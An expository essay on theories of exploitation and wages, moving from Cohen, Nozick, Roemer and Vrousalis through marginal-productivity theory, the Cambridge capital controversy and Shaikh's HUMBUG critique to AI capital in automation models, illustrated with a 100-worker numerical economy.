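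One reply is that machines also help to create the product. The Mises Institute's *Friday Philosophy* argues that each factor earns what it contributes, so there are no unpaid hours to explain. Cohen answered that providing a machine is not a kind of work, and that the capitalist may be "providing" something that ought not to be his. By 1983 he had concluded that capitalists' profit is exploitation if and only if they are not morally entitled to own the means of production.

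In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick argued that the Marxist definition of exploitation condemns too much. If workers are exploited whenever they don't get back everything they produce, then any society that invests or supports people who can't work exploits them. Suppose the workers in the 100-worker economy owned the machines, and set aside 100 of their 1,000 units for new equipment and 100 for the sick. They would consume only 800 units, so by this definition they would still be exploited. A Marxist might reply that what is wrong is taking the product of someone's labour without consent. But that principle also forbids taxing workers to help the disabled, a conclusion Nozick willingly accepted.

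Cohen denied that his view required workers to get the whole product. Someone who believes goods should go to those who need them can object to profit because capitalists don't receive it on the basis of need. But Nozick's challenge still applied wherever Marxists relied on the worker's ownership of her own labour. According to *Analytical Marxism*, an article in *Radical Philosophy*, Cohen eventually conceded that the Marxist doctrine of exploitation was "flagrantly incongruent with even the minimal principle of the welfare state".

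Nozick could still object after the question moves to ownership, because he thought that very unequal ownership could be just if it arose through honest work, saving and voluntary exchange. Philosophers call this cleanly generated capitalism. Cohen later held that a worker under it is still exploited, since she hands over part of her product only because someone else owns the machines. This argument persuades only those who already think that such a difference in ownership is a bad reason for the transfer.

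### Roemer, Wright and Vrousalis

The American economist Roemer proposed a test for exploitation that compares how people fare in the present economy with how they would fare if they withdrew from it. In Yoshihara's account, capitalists exploit workers if three conditions hold. First, workers would be better off if they left, each with their own skills and an equal share of society's transferable assets. Second, capitalists would be worse off if they left on the same terms. Third, capitalists would be worse off if the workers left with only what they own now.

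Suppose that ten people who do no work own the machines in the 100-worker economy, where output is 10 × √(workers × machines). If the workers left with an equal share of the machines per person, about 91, they would produce about 953 units instead of receiving 500 in wages. The ten owners would have to work the other nine machines themselves and would make about 95 units instead of receiving 500. If the workers left without any machines, the owners would make only about 316 units by running all 100 themselves. The economy passes all three tests, and the calculation uses a neoclassical production formula without labour values.

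Roemer concluded that unequal exchange of labour is not wrong in itself, which many Marxists disliked. In his example, two people have equal talents and equal assets, but one is lazy and the other loves work. When she finishes working with her own equipment, she borrows his and gives him part of what she makes with it. He lives partly on her labour, and Roemer saw nothing unjust in that. He thought the injustice lay in the distribution of assets, so a theory of fair distribution could replace a theory of exploitation. Cohen replied that Roemer had confused the cause of the wrong with the wrong itself. In Cohen's view, unequal ownership causes the unjust transfer, but the ownership is unjust because it tends to produce such transfers.

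Erik Olin Wright, an American sociologist, thought that a theory of unfair shares misses something about how exploiters and exploited are connected. His definition has three parts: the exploiters' welfare depends on the exploited being worse off, it does so because the exploited have no access to some productive resource, and the exploiters gain by appropriating the labour of the people they exclude. He compared European settlers in South Africa and North America. Both groups took the land, but the settlers in South Africa then lived off the labour of the people they had dispossessed, on farms and later in mines. The settlers in North America mostly had no use for that labour, and Wright calls what they did non-exploitative oppression. He didn't mean that it was milder, since people who need no work from those they exclude can drive them out or kill them, whereas exploiters need them alive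 to work.

Nicholas Vrousalis argues in *Exploitation, Vulnerability, and Social Domination* that exploitation is a form of domination, and that Cohen and Roemer were both mistaken to define it by the injustice of the underlying distribution. On his definition, one person exploits another by using the other's economic vulnerability to appropriate the fruits of their labour. A gift of labour is therefore not exploitation, and neither is a tax to support disabled people, unless somebody uses power over the taxpayer to enrich himself. This makes Nozick's examples much less persuasive.

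Vrousalis illustrates the difference with the fable of the ant, who worked all summer, and the grasshopper, who sang. In winter the grasshopper needs shelter. If the ant does nothing, she has 10 units of welfare and he has 1. If she lets him in on condition that he signs a sweatshop contract, she has 12 and he has 2. If she lets him in free, she has 9 and he has 3. None of the three outcomes is unfair under Roemer's account of distribution, because the grasshopper's plight results from his own choices. Vrousalis holds that the sweatshop contract is worse than free shelter because the ant uses the grasshopper's need to enrich herself. If Vrousalis is right, exploitation can occur even in cleanly generated capitalism, since the ant earned her shelter by working.

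The contract is harder to criticise when the alternative is doing nothing, which leaves the grasshopper with less. A defender of the contract can ask how the ant wrongs him by making an offer he is better off accepting. The fable also has only one ant, whereas a worker in a competitive labour market can refuse any particular employer and go to the next, so she is vulnerable to owners in general. Yoshihara notes that the claim that wealth gives capitalists a systematic bargaining advantage over workers still needs a step-by-step economic argument.

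## The marginal-productivity theory of wages

The marginal-productivity theory predicts the wage that results when workers can move freely between competing employers. It starts from an employer's decision about how many people to hire.

### The hiring rule

Suppose one owner has 10 of the 100 machines in the 100-worker economy. Her output is 10 × √(10 × workers). The going wage is 5 units a day, and she is too small an employer to change it, so she can choose only how many workers to hire.

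| Workers | Output | What the last worker adds | What the owner keeps after wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 89.4 | 5.8 | 49.4 |
| 9 | 94.9 | 5.4 | 49.9 |
| 10 | 100.0 | 5.1 | 50.0 |
| 11 | 104.9 | 4.9 | 49.9 |
| 12 | 109.5 | 4.7 | 49.5 |

She does best with ten workers. The tenth adds 5.1 units and costs 5, while an eleventh would add only 4.9 for the same cost. Wicksteed (1894), in *An Essay on the Co-ordination of the Laws of Distribution*, called rules of this kind truisms and applied the same one to land and pickaxes. He still wrote it out in mathematics, because economists who assumed it in one sentence often contradicted it in the next.

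In general, let *Y* be a firm's output, *L* its workers, *K* its machines, *p* the price of its product, *w* the wage and *r* the rental of a machine. Its profit is *pY* − *wL* − *rK*. If the firm takes *p* and *w* as given, another worker raises profit as long as *p* times her marginal product is more than *w*. The firm therefore stops hiring where

*w* = *p* × marginal product of labour

The right-hand side is the marginal revenue product, the extra revenue from one more unit of labour. If the good sells for £2, a marginal product of 5 units means a wage of £10. In the one-good economy wages and output are in the same units, so *p* is 1.

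The production function for the whole economy is

*Y* = 10 × √(*KL*)

and differentiating it gives

marginal product of labour = 5 × √(*K*/*L*)

marginal product of a machine = 5 × √(*L*/*K*)

With 100 of each, both are 5, which gives the wage, the rental and the equal shares of the original example.

Clark explained that a marginal product is a net figure. If a 101st worker joins the economy, she makes about 9.95 units a day, like everybody else. But she needs equipment that the others were using, so their combined output falls from 1,000 units to about 995. Her marginal product is her own output minus that loss, or just under 5 units. Clark also warned against looking for a particular marginal worker, such as the newest or the least able. The workers in the example are alike, so if an employer refuses any one of them a wage of 6 units and she leaves, the employer loses only about 5.

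This argument assumes that 100 machines can occupy 101 people. Clark answered that capital changes its form. With the same capital and twice the workers, a society would have two sailing ships instead of one steamer. (This treats capital as an amount that stays the same while the equipment changes, an idea that later came under attack.) In *The Theory of Wages* (1932), the British economist John Hicks added that the change takes time because firms adjust as they replace their machines. With existing plant, adding a worker may raise output by much less than her full marginal product, and removing one may lower it by much more.

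For this reason Hicks denied that wages always, or even normally, equal marginal products, and held that they do so only in full equilibrium. When the wage is below the marginal product, employers have a reason to hire more people, and their competition pushes the wage up. Clark had compared the equilibrium wage to the level surface of a stormy sea, with actual wages moving above and below it like waves. The theory is therefore harder to test than it looks from the formula. Both men expected gaps between pay and marginal product in individual years, so evidence against them would have to show a gap that lasts.

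### Why the rule needs a supply of labour

The hiring rule can be turned round to give the number of workers that owners want at each wage:

*L* = 25*K*/*w*²

With 100 machines, employers want 156 workers at a wage of 4, 100 at a wage of 5 and 69 at a wage of 6. The wage equals the marginal product in all three cases, so the rule alone can't explain why the wage is 5. We also have to know that exactly 100 people are willing to work for 5.

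In his contribution to *Economic Essays*, a volume in Clark's honour, the American economist Paul Douglas objected that Clark took the supplies of labour and capital as given and never asked what determined them. Böhm-Bawerk had complained that Clark treated capital as if it had dropped from heaven. Douglas pointed out that 42 million workers with $100 billion of capital would have a higher marginal product than 84 million with $50 billion, and that a large change in pay might change how many people offered to work.

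How much workers gain from investment depends heavily on the supply of labor. Suppose the number of machines doubles to 200. If exactly 100 people work whatever the pay, the wage rises to about 7.1. If each extra unit of pay attracts 20 more workers, the wage rises to 6.3 and 126 people work. If an unlimited number of people are ready to work for 5, employment doubles to 200 and the wage doesn't rise.

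The third case is close to Ricardo's account of wages and to the simplest version of Marx's. It is also consistent with the hiring rule, because the 200th worker adds 5 units and receives 5. Evidence that wages equal marginal products would therefore not refute Marx's account of wages. A Marxist can agree that employers stop hiring when the next worker would add less than her wage, and still hold that the reserve army keeps pay near the customary standard of living. He disagrees with the neoclassical economist about what governs the supply of workers and whether owners' income comes from the machines or from unpaid labour.

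### Whether the payments add up

The 100-worker economy would produce nothing without workers and nothing without machines. If workers and machine owners each claimed all the output that would be lost without their contribution, their claims would total 2,000 units, twice the actual product of 1,000. Douglas noted in his essay that with more inputs, including land, such claims would reach nearly four times the product. Paying inputs their marginal products avoids this problem, but it isn't obvious that those payments would total exactly 1,000.

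Economists before Wicksteed had mostly avoided the difficulty by treating one income as whatever was left after the others were paid. In the usual theory, that income was rent. The American economist Francis Walker later explained wages the same way. Wicksteed wrote the two theories as equations and showed that each took as given the income that the other was meant to explain. Together they amount to a single equation with two unknowns, which can't determine either income.

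His own solution assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that increasing every input by some percentage increases output by the same percentage. Add one worker and one machine to the example, 1% more of each. Output rises by 1%, or 10 units. The worker accounts for 5 of these and the machine for 5. Since the economy has 100 times as many workers and machines as this small addition, paying all of them at the same rates uses up 100 times 10 units, which is the whole product. In symbols,

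*Y* = *L* × (marginal product of labour) + *K* × (marginal product of a machine)

This is a case of a theorem that the eighteenth-century mathematician Leonhard Euler proved for all functions with constant returns.

With increasing returns, paying every worker and machine its marginal product would take more than the total output. Suppose that 100 workers and 100 machines still make 1,000 units, but output is now proportional to (*KL*)^0.6, so that 1% more of both raises output by 1.2%. The marginal product of each worker and each machine is then 6 units, and paying them all at that rate would take 1,200 units, so somebody must get less. Large firms would also have lower costs per unit than small ones, so competition would be unlikely to last. With an exponent of 0.4, returns are decreasing, and the payments come to only 800 units, which leaves 200 for whoever owns the firm.

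Wicksteed knew that constant returns were a strong assumption. He thought that repeating a process exactly may double the physical product, but doesn't double revenue if the extra goods sell only at a lower price. He concluded that the proof was approximately right for a small competitor and wrong for a monopoly. The Irish economist Francis Edgeworth mocked the proof's generality, writing of "a magnificence in this generalisation which recalls the youth of philosophy". Wicksteed later became dissatisfied with his proof but did not withdraw the conclusion.

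Walras and the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell found a weaker condition, which Hicks set out in an appendix. If a firm's average cost falls as the firm grows and then rises beyond a certain size, competition forces firms to the size at which average cost is lowest. Near that size, a slight change of scale leaves average cost almost unchanged, so returns are constant at that point and the payments add up to the whole product.

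But the theory requires very large firms to be inefficient. If average cost keeps falling as a firm grows, competitive equilibrium is impossible, and if it falls and then stays flat, the theory can't determine how output is divided among firms. Hicks acknowledged both problems, which he took from Sraffa. He also saw that a larger workforce might allow firms to specialise more, so that a worker adds more to the economy than to her own employer's output. Under competition, her employer would then pay her only what she adds to its own output. Hicks thought the difference was probably not very great, but he gave no measurement.

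### More capital per worker

In the economy's production function, labour's income is 5 × √(*KL*), which is half of output however many workers and machines there are. This is a peculiarity of the formula. Hicks invented the elasticity of substitution to describe what happens in general. In the form economists now use, it is

σ = percentage change in *K*/*L* ÷ percentage change in *w*/*r*

where the second change is the one that competition brings about when capital per worker changes. If machines are good substitutes for workers, owners can put many more of them to use before their rental falls much relative to the wage, so σ is high.

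Suppose machines per worker rise by 10%. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) is 2, the wage rises by about 5% relative to the rental price of machines. The owners' share of income grows because the increase in machines per worker outweighs the fall in their relative price. If σ is 0.5, the wage rises by about 20% relative to the rental price, and labour's share grows. If σ is 1, the two changes offset each other and the shares stay the same. More capital per worker therefore lowers the labour share if σ is above 1 and raises it if σ is below 1.

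The table shows what happens when the number of machines doubles to 200 and the number of workers stays at 100. Every row starts from an output of 1,000 units. The labour share starts at 50% in every row except the first, where the hiring rule can't determine the starting wage.

| σ | Output | Wage | Rental of a machine | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (one operator per machine) | 1,000 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 100% |
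| 0.5 | 1,333 | 8.9 | 2.2 | 67% |
| 1 | 1,414 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 50% |
| 2 | 1,457 | 6.0 | 4.3 | 41% |
| Infinite (a machine can replace a worker) | 1,500 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 33% |

When σ is 2, labour's share falls from 50% to 41% while the wage rises by a fifth. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) fits this type of production function to data from several countries and estimates how much wages rise when labour's share falls by one percentage point.

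Hicks's separate rule for absolute incomes is that more of one input raises the combined income of all the others. If labour and machines are the only inputs, extra machines therefore can't reduce the wage. With three inputs, more of one may reduce the income of another. For example, more bakers can lower confectioners' income if bakers can easily switch to making confectionery. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), AI and workers compete to do the same tasks, and ordinary capital assists both. More AI lowers the labour share if σ between workers and AI is above 1, but lowers the wage only if σ is above about 3.

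Hicks didn't think of σ as a fact of engineering. When machines become relatively cheap, consumers can buy more of the goods that need a lot of machinery, firms can adopt known methods that did not pay before, and inventors can look for new ones. He expected σ to fall in an economy without inventions, as firms ran out of good uses for capital, so labour's share would eventually rise. Active invention would keep σ high. He therefore thought that periods of fast-growing real wages would probably also be periods of a falling labour share. The Spectator (1933) remarked that for once a pure theorist agreed with the Marxians, which was true of the share but not of the forecast for wages. (Hicks later rejected his own book, too harshly in the opinion of Flatau (2002), in *Hicks's The Theory of Wages*.)

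The case of σ equal to 1 owes its fame to Douglas and the mathematician Charles Cobb. According to Douglas (1967), in *Comments on the Cobb-Douglas Production Function*, he plotted employment, fixed capital and output in American manufacturing from 1899 to 1922, and saw that output usually lay between the other two, nearer to labour. Cobb suggested the formula

*Y* = *bL*^*k* × *K*^(1−*k*)

where *b* is a constant. The running example has the same form, with *k* equal to one half. They published their result in 1928, with *k* at about 0.75. Under competition, labour should then receive 75% of the product, and the best available estimate of its share in manufacturing for 1909–19 was 74.1%. Douglas later stopped assuming constant returns and let the data determine both exponents. They still added up to about 1, with labour's nearer to 0.65.

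The match may only reflect accounting, even though it looks like striking confirmation of the theory. Value added equals wages plus profits by definition. If labour's share stays near three quarters, and wage and profit rates change smoothly, output will follow a Cobb–Douglas formula with exponents near 0.75 and 0.25 even if no employer hires by the marginal rule. Samuelson made this objection in 1979, and Felipe and Adams (2005), in *"A Theory of Production": The Estimation of the Cobb-Douglas Function*, concluded that he was right.

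Economists also haven't settled whether σ is 1. The Harvard economist Pol Antràs got significantly lower estimates for the United States once he allowed technical progress to favour one input over the other, and concluded that the Cobb–Douglas formula does not describe the economy well. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) still treats the question as open, and expresses doubt that σ is stable at all. So the theory gives a precise condition for a falling labour share, but economists disagree about whether that condition holds.

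### What the derivation assumes

The derivation assumes competition, full information, smooth substitution and known effort, and it takes the ownership of assets as given. Neoclassical economists have built models that drop one or more of the first four assumptions.

Models of imperfect competition drop the assumption that firms take wages and prices as given. A firm that must cut its price to sell more gains less revenue from another worker than the price times her marginal product, so it hires fewer people. A firm that must raise all its workers' pay to attract one more has monopsony power and pays less than the marginal revenue product.

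Clark's argument that another employer will pay what the first refuses also requires workers to know about other jobs and to move at no cost. Search models drop these assumptions. If a worker adds 5 units where she is but can expect only 4 from leaving and looking for another job, both she and her employer prefer any wage between 4 and 5 to parting, so they have to bargain over the difference. Hicks had considered a narrower gap, like the one in the first table, where any wage between 4.9 and 5.1 makes ten workers the best number. He argued that differences between firms make such a gap too small to notice, because even a slight rise in the wage leads some firm to hire fewer people. Those differences don't remove the gap that search creates, because finding a new job or a new worker is still costly however many firms there are.

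With smooth substitution, a firm can always use slightly more labour and slightly less capital. Where each machine needs exactly one operator, as in the first row of the last table, the hiring rule allows any wage from 0 to 10. In the task models of Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, production consists of tasks that either people or machines perform. Automation then moves tasks from people to machines, and new tasks can create work for people again.

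The production function also treats a day's labour as a known amount of work. Hicks himself described evidence against this. Employers in the early factories worked people for so long that shorter hours sometimes increased output, and most employers did not realise this until the state and the unions forced them to shorten hours. An employer who shortened hours when others did not would have lost output at first, and might then have lost his rested, more productive workers to firms offering more pay for longer hours.

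In efficiency-wage models, effort depends on pay. Suppose people work a quarter harder for 6 units than for 5, and no other wage buys effort more cheaply. An owner paying 6 gets an ordinary day's effort for 4.8, so she pays 6 although nobody forces her to. With 100 machines, owners hire about 87 people at that wage. The other 13 would accept less, but they stay unemployed because an owner who hired them at 5 would get less work for her money. The wage still equals what the last worker adds. Like Marx's theory, these models start from the fact that an employer who buys labour power still has to get the workers to work.

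The assumption about ownership is different, because the wage in this theory depends on how many machines there are but not on who owns them. As long as everyone keeps working as before, the wage and the marginal products are the same whether ten people own the 100 machines or each worker owns one. Models of economic growth explain how saving adds to the stock of machines, but they usually take the initial distribution of ownership as given.

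## Whether capital can be measured independently of profit

The 100 machines in the running example are identical, so we can count them and ask what one more would add. Real economies use different kinds of capital, such as looms, ships and office blocks. When Clark wrote that the same capital could take the form of one steamer or two sailing ships, he assumed that we could tell when the capital was the same. In 1953 the English economist Joan Robinson complained that his successors had never explained how. She said that teachers taught students to write output as a function of labour and capital, then hurried them on, hoping they would "forget to ask in what units K is measured".

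Her article began the Cambridge capital controversy, which lasted until the mid-1970s. Robinson and Sraffa worked in Cambridge, England, and their main opponents, Samuelson and Robert Solow, taught at MIT in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

### The circularity charge

Looms and ships have no common physical unit, so adding them up as capital requires prices. Cohen and Harcourt (2003), in *Whatever Happened to the Cambridge Capital Theory Controversies?*, describe two ways to value a machine: by what it cost to produce, or by what its future output is worth today. Making and using a machine both take time, so either calculation needs a rate of profit, which the marginal product of capital was supposed to explain.

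Suppose a loom takes 100 days of labour, all done one year before it is ready, and a ship takes 80 days, all done four years before. If the daily wage is 1 and there is no profit, the loom costs 100 and the ship 80. At a profit rate of 5% a year they cost 105 and 97, and at 10% they cost 110 and 117. The ship is therefore less capital than the loom at 5% and more at 10%, though neither has changed physically.

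Sraffa explained the difficulty to Robinson in a 1936 letter and made its full significance clear in his 1960 book. He later asked what use a quantity of capital could be in determining the rate of interest if it depends on that rate.

In the 100-worker economy, too, a machine's marginal product explains its rental of 5 units a day, but the rate of profit is that rental divided by the machine's price. If machines and consumer goods are the same good, as in the simplest growth models, a unit of capital always costs one unit of output, so marginal product also explains the rate of profit. Otherwise, the machine's price depends partly on the rate of profit.

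That isn't necessarily a fallacy, because prices and the profit rate can be unknowns in the same set of equations. The American economist Irving Fisher had already defended this view of interest in 1907, against Böhm-Bawerk's objection that simultaneous equations don't identify a cause. But Clark also held that interest falls as capital increases, other things being equal, and a single counterexample is enough to refute that as a general law.

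### Samuelson's champagne

Samuelson (1966), in *A Summing Up*, supplied one himself, although he had earlier defended the simple theory. His economy makes champagne from labour, time and free grapes. In technique A, 7 units of labour make brandy, which is champagne two periods after the work began. In technique B, 2 units of labour make grape juice three periods before the champagne is ready, and 6 more units shake the wine in the last period. With a wage of 1 and a profit rate of *r* per period, the costs are

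A: 7(1 + *r*)²

B: 2(1 + *r*)³ + 6(1 + *r*)

| Profit rate per period | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.00 | 8.00 | A |
| 25% | 10.94 | 11.41 | A |
| 50% | 15.75 | 15.75 | equal |
| 75% | 21.44 | 21.22 | B |
| 100% | 28.00 | 28.00 | equal |
| 125% | 35.44 | 36.28 | A |
| 150% | 43.75 | 46.25 | A |

When the profit rate is zero, A is cheaper because it uses less labour in total. Between 50% and 100%, B is cheaper because most of its labour is applied only one period before output, while all of A's is applied two periods before. At very high rates, A is cheaper again because of the compound profit on the 2 units of labour that B needs three periods before output. This return to A as the profit rate rises is called reswitching.

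To test Clark's claim, suppose the economy produces a steady flow of champagne. Its capital is the wages advanced and the drink still in process. At a profit rate of 100%, capital per worker is worth 3 periods' wages under A and 2.5 under B. At 50%, it is worth 2.5 under A and about 1.9 under B. The two methods cost the same at these two rates, called switch points, and A is more capital-intensive at both. Owners use A at a profit rate of 110% but B at 90%, so capital per worker is lower at the lower profit rate. Economists call this capital-reversing. A lower profit rate goes with more capital, as the simple theory predicts, only at the 50% switch point.

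Output per worker is also lower, one-eighth of a unit instead of one-seventh. Vienneau (2008) quotes Samuelson's later admission that he "wrongly took for granted" that output per worker must rise as the interest rate falls.

The same switch upsets a common argument about wages. At a profit rate of 90% a unit of labour earns about 0.040 units of champagne, and at 110% about 0.032. The lower wage ought to encourage owners to use more labour, but they choose the method that needs 7 units of it per unit of champagne instead of 8. (The profit rates look absurd only if a period is a year. If it is ten years, 50% and 100% are about 4% and 7% a year.)

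Samuelson conceded that the simple neoclassical account "cannot be universally valid". *Refuting Samuelson's Capitulation on the Re-switching of Techniques* (2019) disputes the concession, though it reproduces his costs and both switch points.

Robinson came to think reswitching was unimportant compared with another objection. The table compares economies that have each settled at their own profit rate. An economy that moved from one rate to another would have to run down one set of half-finished goods and build up another while prices changed. She compared the usual method to running still photographs through a projector and mistaking the result for a film of capital accumulating.

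### Many machines, many marginal products

Frank Hahn and Christopher Bliss answered for the neoclassical side with general equilibrium theory, which treats every kind of machine as a separate input. Looms and ships each have their own marginal product, so nobody has to add them together. The wage rule still holds, because the marginal product of labour requires only that the machines stay fixed while one more person starts work.

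Accepting this reply means giving up Clark's claim. Bliss concluded that general equilibrium theory does not support the idea that an input is cheaper in an economy that has more of it. Hahn said the theory "is not committed to a relative scarcity theory of distribution". Lazzarini (2015) adds that the reply also means giving up a uniform rate of return on the cost of producing capital goods. If an economy starts with given numbers of looms and ships, their rentals might yield 12% on the cost of a new loom and 4% on that of a new ship. Owners would then build looms until the two returns were equal, but by then the economy would no longer have the numbers it started with. Clark, Ricardo and Marx all wanted to explain the rate that this process leads to.

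None of this establishes Marx's explanation of profit. The simple versions of the two theories share a weakness, because both assume that every industry combines labour and machines in the same proportion. Samuelson relied on this assumption in 1962 when he tried to show that an economy with many kinds of machine could behave as if it had one kind of capital. It is also the condition under which prices are proportional to labour values. Shaikh, in *Laws of production and laws of algebra*, notes the irony that a theory meant to replace the labour theory of value depends on it.

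### How often reswitching occurs

Economists who use aggregate capital usually reply that reswitching happens only in specially constructed cases, as *Lecture Note 16* (2025), from a course on the history of economic theory, puts it. Sraffa had already rejected this kind of defence, arguing that a theoretical measure must be exact and that any contradiction in it is a defect in the theory. He was right about a law that is supposed to hold in every economy, but how often reswitching happens matters a great deal to someone who wants a usable forecast.

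The German economist Bertram Schefold, who works in Sraffa's tradition, once expected reswitching to be common. He and a doctoral student, Zonghie Han, looked for it in pairs of input–output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, and found it rare. In *The rarity of reswitching explained*, Schefold (2023) reports a similar result for 30 countries with 31 sectors each, where under 2% of the observed switch points showed capital-reversing. He also proves, under several sets of assumptions, that the probability of reswitching between two given methods approaches zero as the number of industries grows. Fabio Petri questions the assumption that possible methods are evenly spread, and a large economy has so many switch points that a few reversals may remain. Still, the evidence makes capital-reversing a poor reason to reject an applied model.

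Schefold doesn't think this rescues the neoclassical theory. With the mathematician Götz Kersting, he estimated how many of a large number of techniques would be the cheapest at some rate of profit. Their formula gives about nine out of a million, but only one or two within the range of profit rates that matters, and those use almost the same capital per worker. If the estimate is right, owners can hardly substitute machines for workers when the wage changes. That is close to the case of one operator per machine, where the hiring rule can't determine the wage. However, the estimate depends on how the techniques are distributed, and it covers the choice among known methods, not the substitution that Hicks expected from consumers and inventors.

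Whether an aggregate model can treat capital as a single quantity depends on how exact the model is meant to be. The treatment is exact in an economy with one good, or where every industry uses inputs in the same proportions. Outside such cases, Solow defended it as a simplification that gives the right order of magnitude. The economist Franklin Fisher was much more pessimistic. He found the conditions for combining firms' production functions into an aggregate one so strict that he called its existence a "non-event". The problem affects labour and output as well as capital.

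A more recent approach builds the aggregate production function from separate industries. Baqaee and Farhi (2018), in *The Microeconomic Foundations of Aggregate Production Functions*, derive the economy-wide elasticity of substitution from the way individual producers use inputs and buy from one another. The aggregate function summarises an economy in equilibrium and is not a technology. Baqaee and Farhi accept that diminishing returns may fail for aggregate capital even when they hold for every machine.

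### Fitting a curve to HUMBUG

Solow's defence relied on the data, where Cobb–Douglas functions often fit very well. The objection that Samuelson made in 1979, that such a fit may only reflect accounting, has a longer history, and Anwar Shaikh gave it its most memorable form. It begins with the identity

*Q* = *wL* + *rK*

where *Q* is value added, *w* the average wage, *L* labour, *r* the average rate of profit and *K* the money value of capital. This is true by definition, since *r* is whatever makes it true. If labour's share of value added is a constant *a*, then

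growth of *Q* = *a* × (growth of *w* + growth of *L*) + (1 − *a*) × (growth of *r* + growth of *K*)

Collecting the wage and profit terms into a single factor *B*, which changes over time, gives

*Q* = *B* × *L*^*a* × *K*^(1−*a*)

This equation looks like a Cobb–Douglas function with constant returns, technical progress and every input paid its marginal product, but it involves no assumptions about production or competition. If labour's share is 75%, wages grow by 2% a year and the profit rate is steady, *B* grows by 1.5% a year. An economist who took the equation for a production function would report that growth as technical progress.

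In 1957, Solow calculated a factor for technical change in the United States from 1909 to 1949, removed it from output per worker, and plotted the remainder against capital per worker. The points lay almost exactly on a Cobb–Douglas curve. Shaikh later invented an economy whose output and capital per worker, when plotted, spell the word HUMBUG. He gave it the profit shares from Solow's data and followed Solow's procedure, and a Cobb–Douglas curve accounted for more than 99% of the variation.

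Solow replied in 1974 that he had meant his method to measure technical change, not to test marginal productivity, and that with nearly constant shares it was bound to give a Cobb–Douglas function. He then refitted the HUMBUG data, assuming that technical progress followed a steady trend instead of calculating it from the shares, and the relationship vanished. He argued that this would not happen with real data, so the criticism failed.

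But Solow did not report the same test on his own American figures. Felipe and McCombie (2025), in *The Aggregate Production Function*, ran it and got a coefficient on capital of −0.08, statistically indistinguishable from zero, compared with 0.35 from Solow's original method. They blame the steady trend, since wages and profit rates rise and fall with the business cycle. Shaikh made the HUMBUG data fit reasonably well by using a more flexible trend, with 16 parameters for 38 observations. A method that flexible can make almost any production function fit, which supports his point that a good fit proves little.

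Solow made a better argument in 1987. He said that if Shaikh's algebra were a valid objection, it would apply equally to a single factory with one physical product and known machines, where a production function plainly does mean something. Felipe and McCombie answer that an economist with physical data can leave prices out of the estimate, and the accounting identity then doesn't determine the result. They simulated ten firms whose true exponents were 0.25 for labour and 0.75 for capital, and had each firm set its price a third above its wage cost per unit. Estimated from money values, the exponents were 0.75 for labour and 0.25 for capital, equal to the income shares. The result was much the same when the physical inputs and outputs were random numbers.

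The critique removes one kind of evidence that employers hire by the marginal rule, but leaves open whether they do. Felipe and McCombie extend it to production functions in which the elasticity of substitution can differ from 1. If they are right, estimates of that elasticity from money values are also suspect, including those economists use to explain a falling labour share.

Marxist evidence can have the same fault. Shaikh later used American input–output data to argue that labour values closely track the money value of what each industry sells. Sabatino (2026), in *Humbug Labor Values*, argues that Shaikh's method rearranges national accounting identities and so produces a high correlation by construction.

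### AI capital as a single input

Models of automation that use one stock of "AI capital" have these problems to different degrees. Adding up that stock requires prices, because a chip that is better for training a model may be worse for running it, and a data centre also needs buildings, cooling and a power supply. Engineers can count compute in operations per second, and if all chips were alike, its marginal product would be as well defined as that of the machines in the 100-worker economy.

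The unit used to measure capital can change how we explain a rise in output. Suppose the price of a computing operation halves, a firm spends the same amount on compute as last year, and its output rises by 20%. Its AI capital hasn't grown in money terms, so the extra output looks like technical progress. But if we count operations, the firm's capital has doubled, and the extra output looks like a modest return on compute. The rate of profit on a data centre also depends on what the chips cost and how soon better ones will replace them, so neither figure gives it.

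Capital-reversing seems to be rare, so the greater risk for these models is in estimating the elasticity of substitution between AI and workers, on which their wage forecasts depend. An economist who estimated it from firms' revenue, wage bills and spending on AI might recover only the accounting identity. An insurer could get more direct evidence by giving some teams twice as much compute as others and counting the claims each team settles correctly.

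## What marginal product and efficiency say about fair pay

Clark's argument that competitive wages are fair has four premises: competitive employers pay each worker her marginal product, her marginal product is what she creates, a machine's owner creates whatever the machine adds to output, and people have a right to what they create. If all four hold, employers keep nothing that belongs to their workers. Clark thought that private property rests on the right to what one creates, so a system that made workers give up part of what they created would be an "institutional robbery".

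Whether wages do equal marginal products is a matter for evidence. The other three premises would still need a defence if they did.

### What one worker creates

In the economy of 100 workers and 100 machines, output per worker is 10 units and the hundredth worker adds 5. Suppose the machines are in place and the workers arrive one at a time. The first adds 100 units because she has every machine to herself, the second adds 41, and the hundredth adds 5. Together they add 1,000 units, but a wage of 5 pays them only 500 in total. The other 500 are inframarginal output, the amount the earlier workers added beyond what the last one did.

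Clark answered that the workers are interchangeable, so each creates only the 5 units or so that would be lost if she left. He then claimed that the pay of the workforce as a whole would also equal its product. But if all 100 left, output would fall by 1,000. Clark's defenders can say that the first worker's 100 units came mostly from having 100 machines, so the inframarginal output belongs to capital. But if the 100 workers are in place first and the machines are added one at a time, the first machine adds 100 units and the hundredth adds 5, so by the same reasoning the inframarginal output seems to belong to labour.

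With constant returns, both calculations give each side 500 units, so Clark's rule is at least consistent. But nobody could identify which 500 of the 1,000 units labour made, because neither side makes anything without the other.

*Marginal Productivity Theory versus the Labor Theory of Property* (Ellerman 2025) objects to the idea that a worker produces her 5 units without using up anything else. A firm that expands at the lowest cost adds workers and machines together. In the example, each additional worker comes with one more machine, so she adds 10 units of output and uses one more day of machine time. If the machine rents for 5 units a day, her net contribution is 5 units, the same as Clark's figure, but it no longer looks like a part of the product that she made alone.

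A worker's marginal product also depends on things she can't control. If another 100 workers arrived and nobody built more machines, her marginal product would fall from 5 units to about 3.5, even though she worked as well as before. More machines would raise it again. Someone who thinks pay should reflect what a person does will find it odd that a worker deserves more or less whenever other people move in or invest.

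### Bargaining and the Shapley value

*The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes another way to share a joint product. Each party is credited with its Shapley value, which is the rise in output when it joins, averaged over all the orders in which the parties could join.

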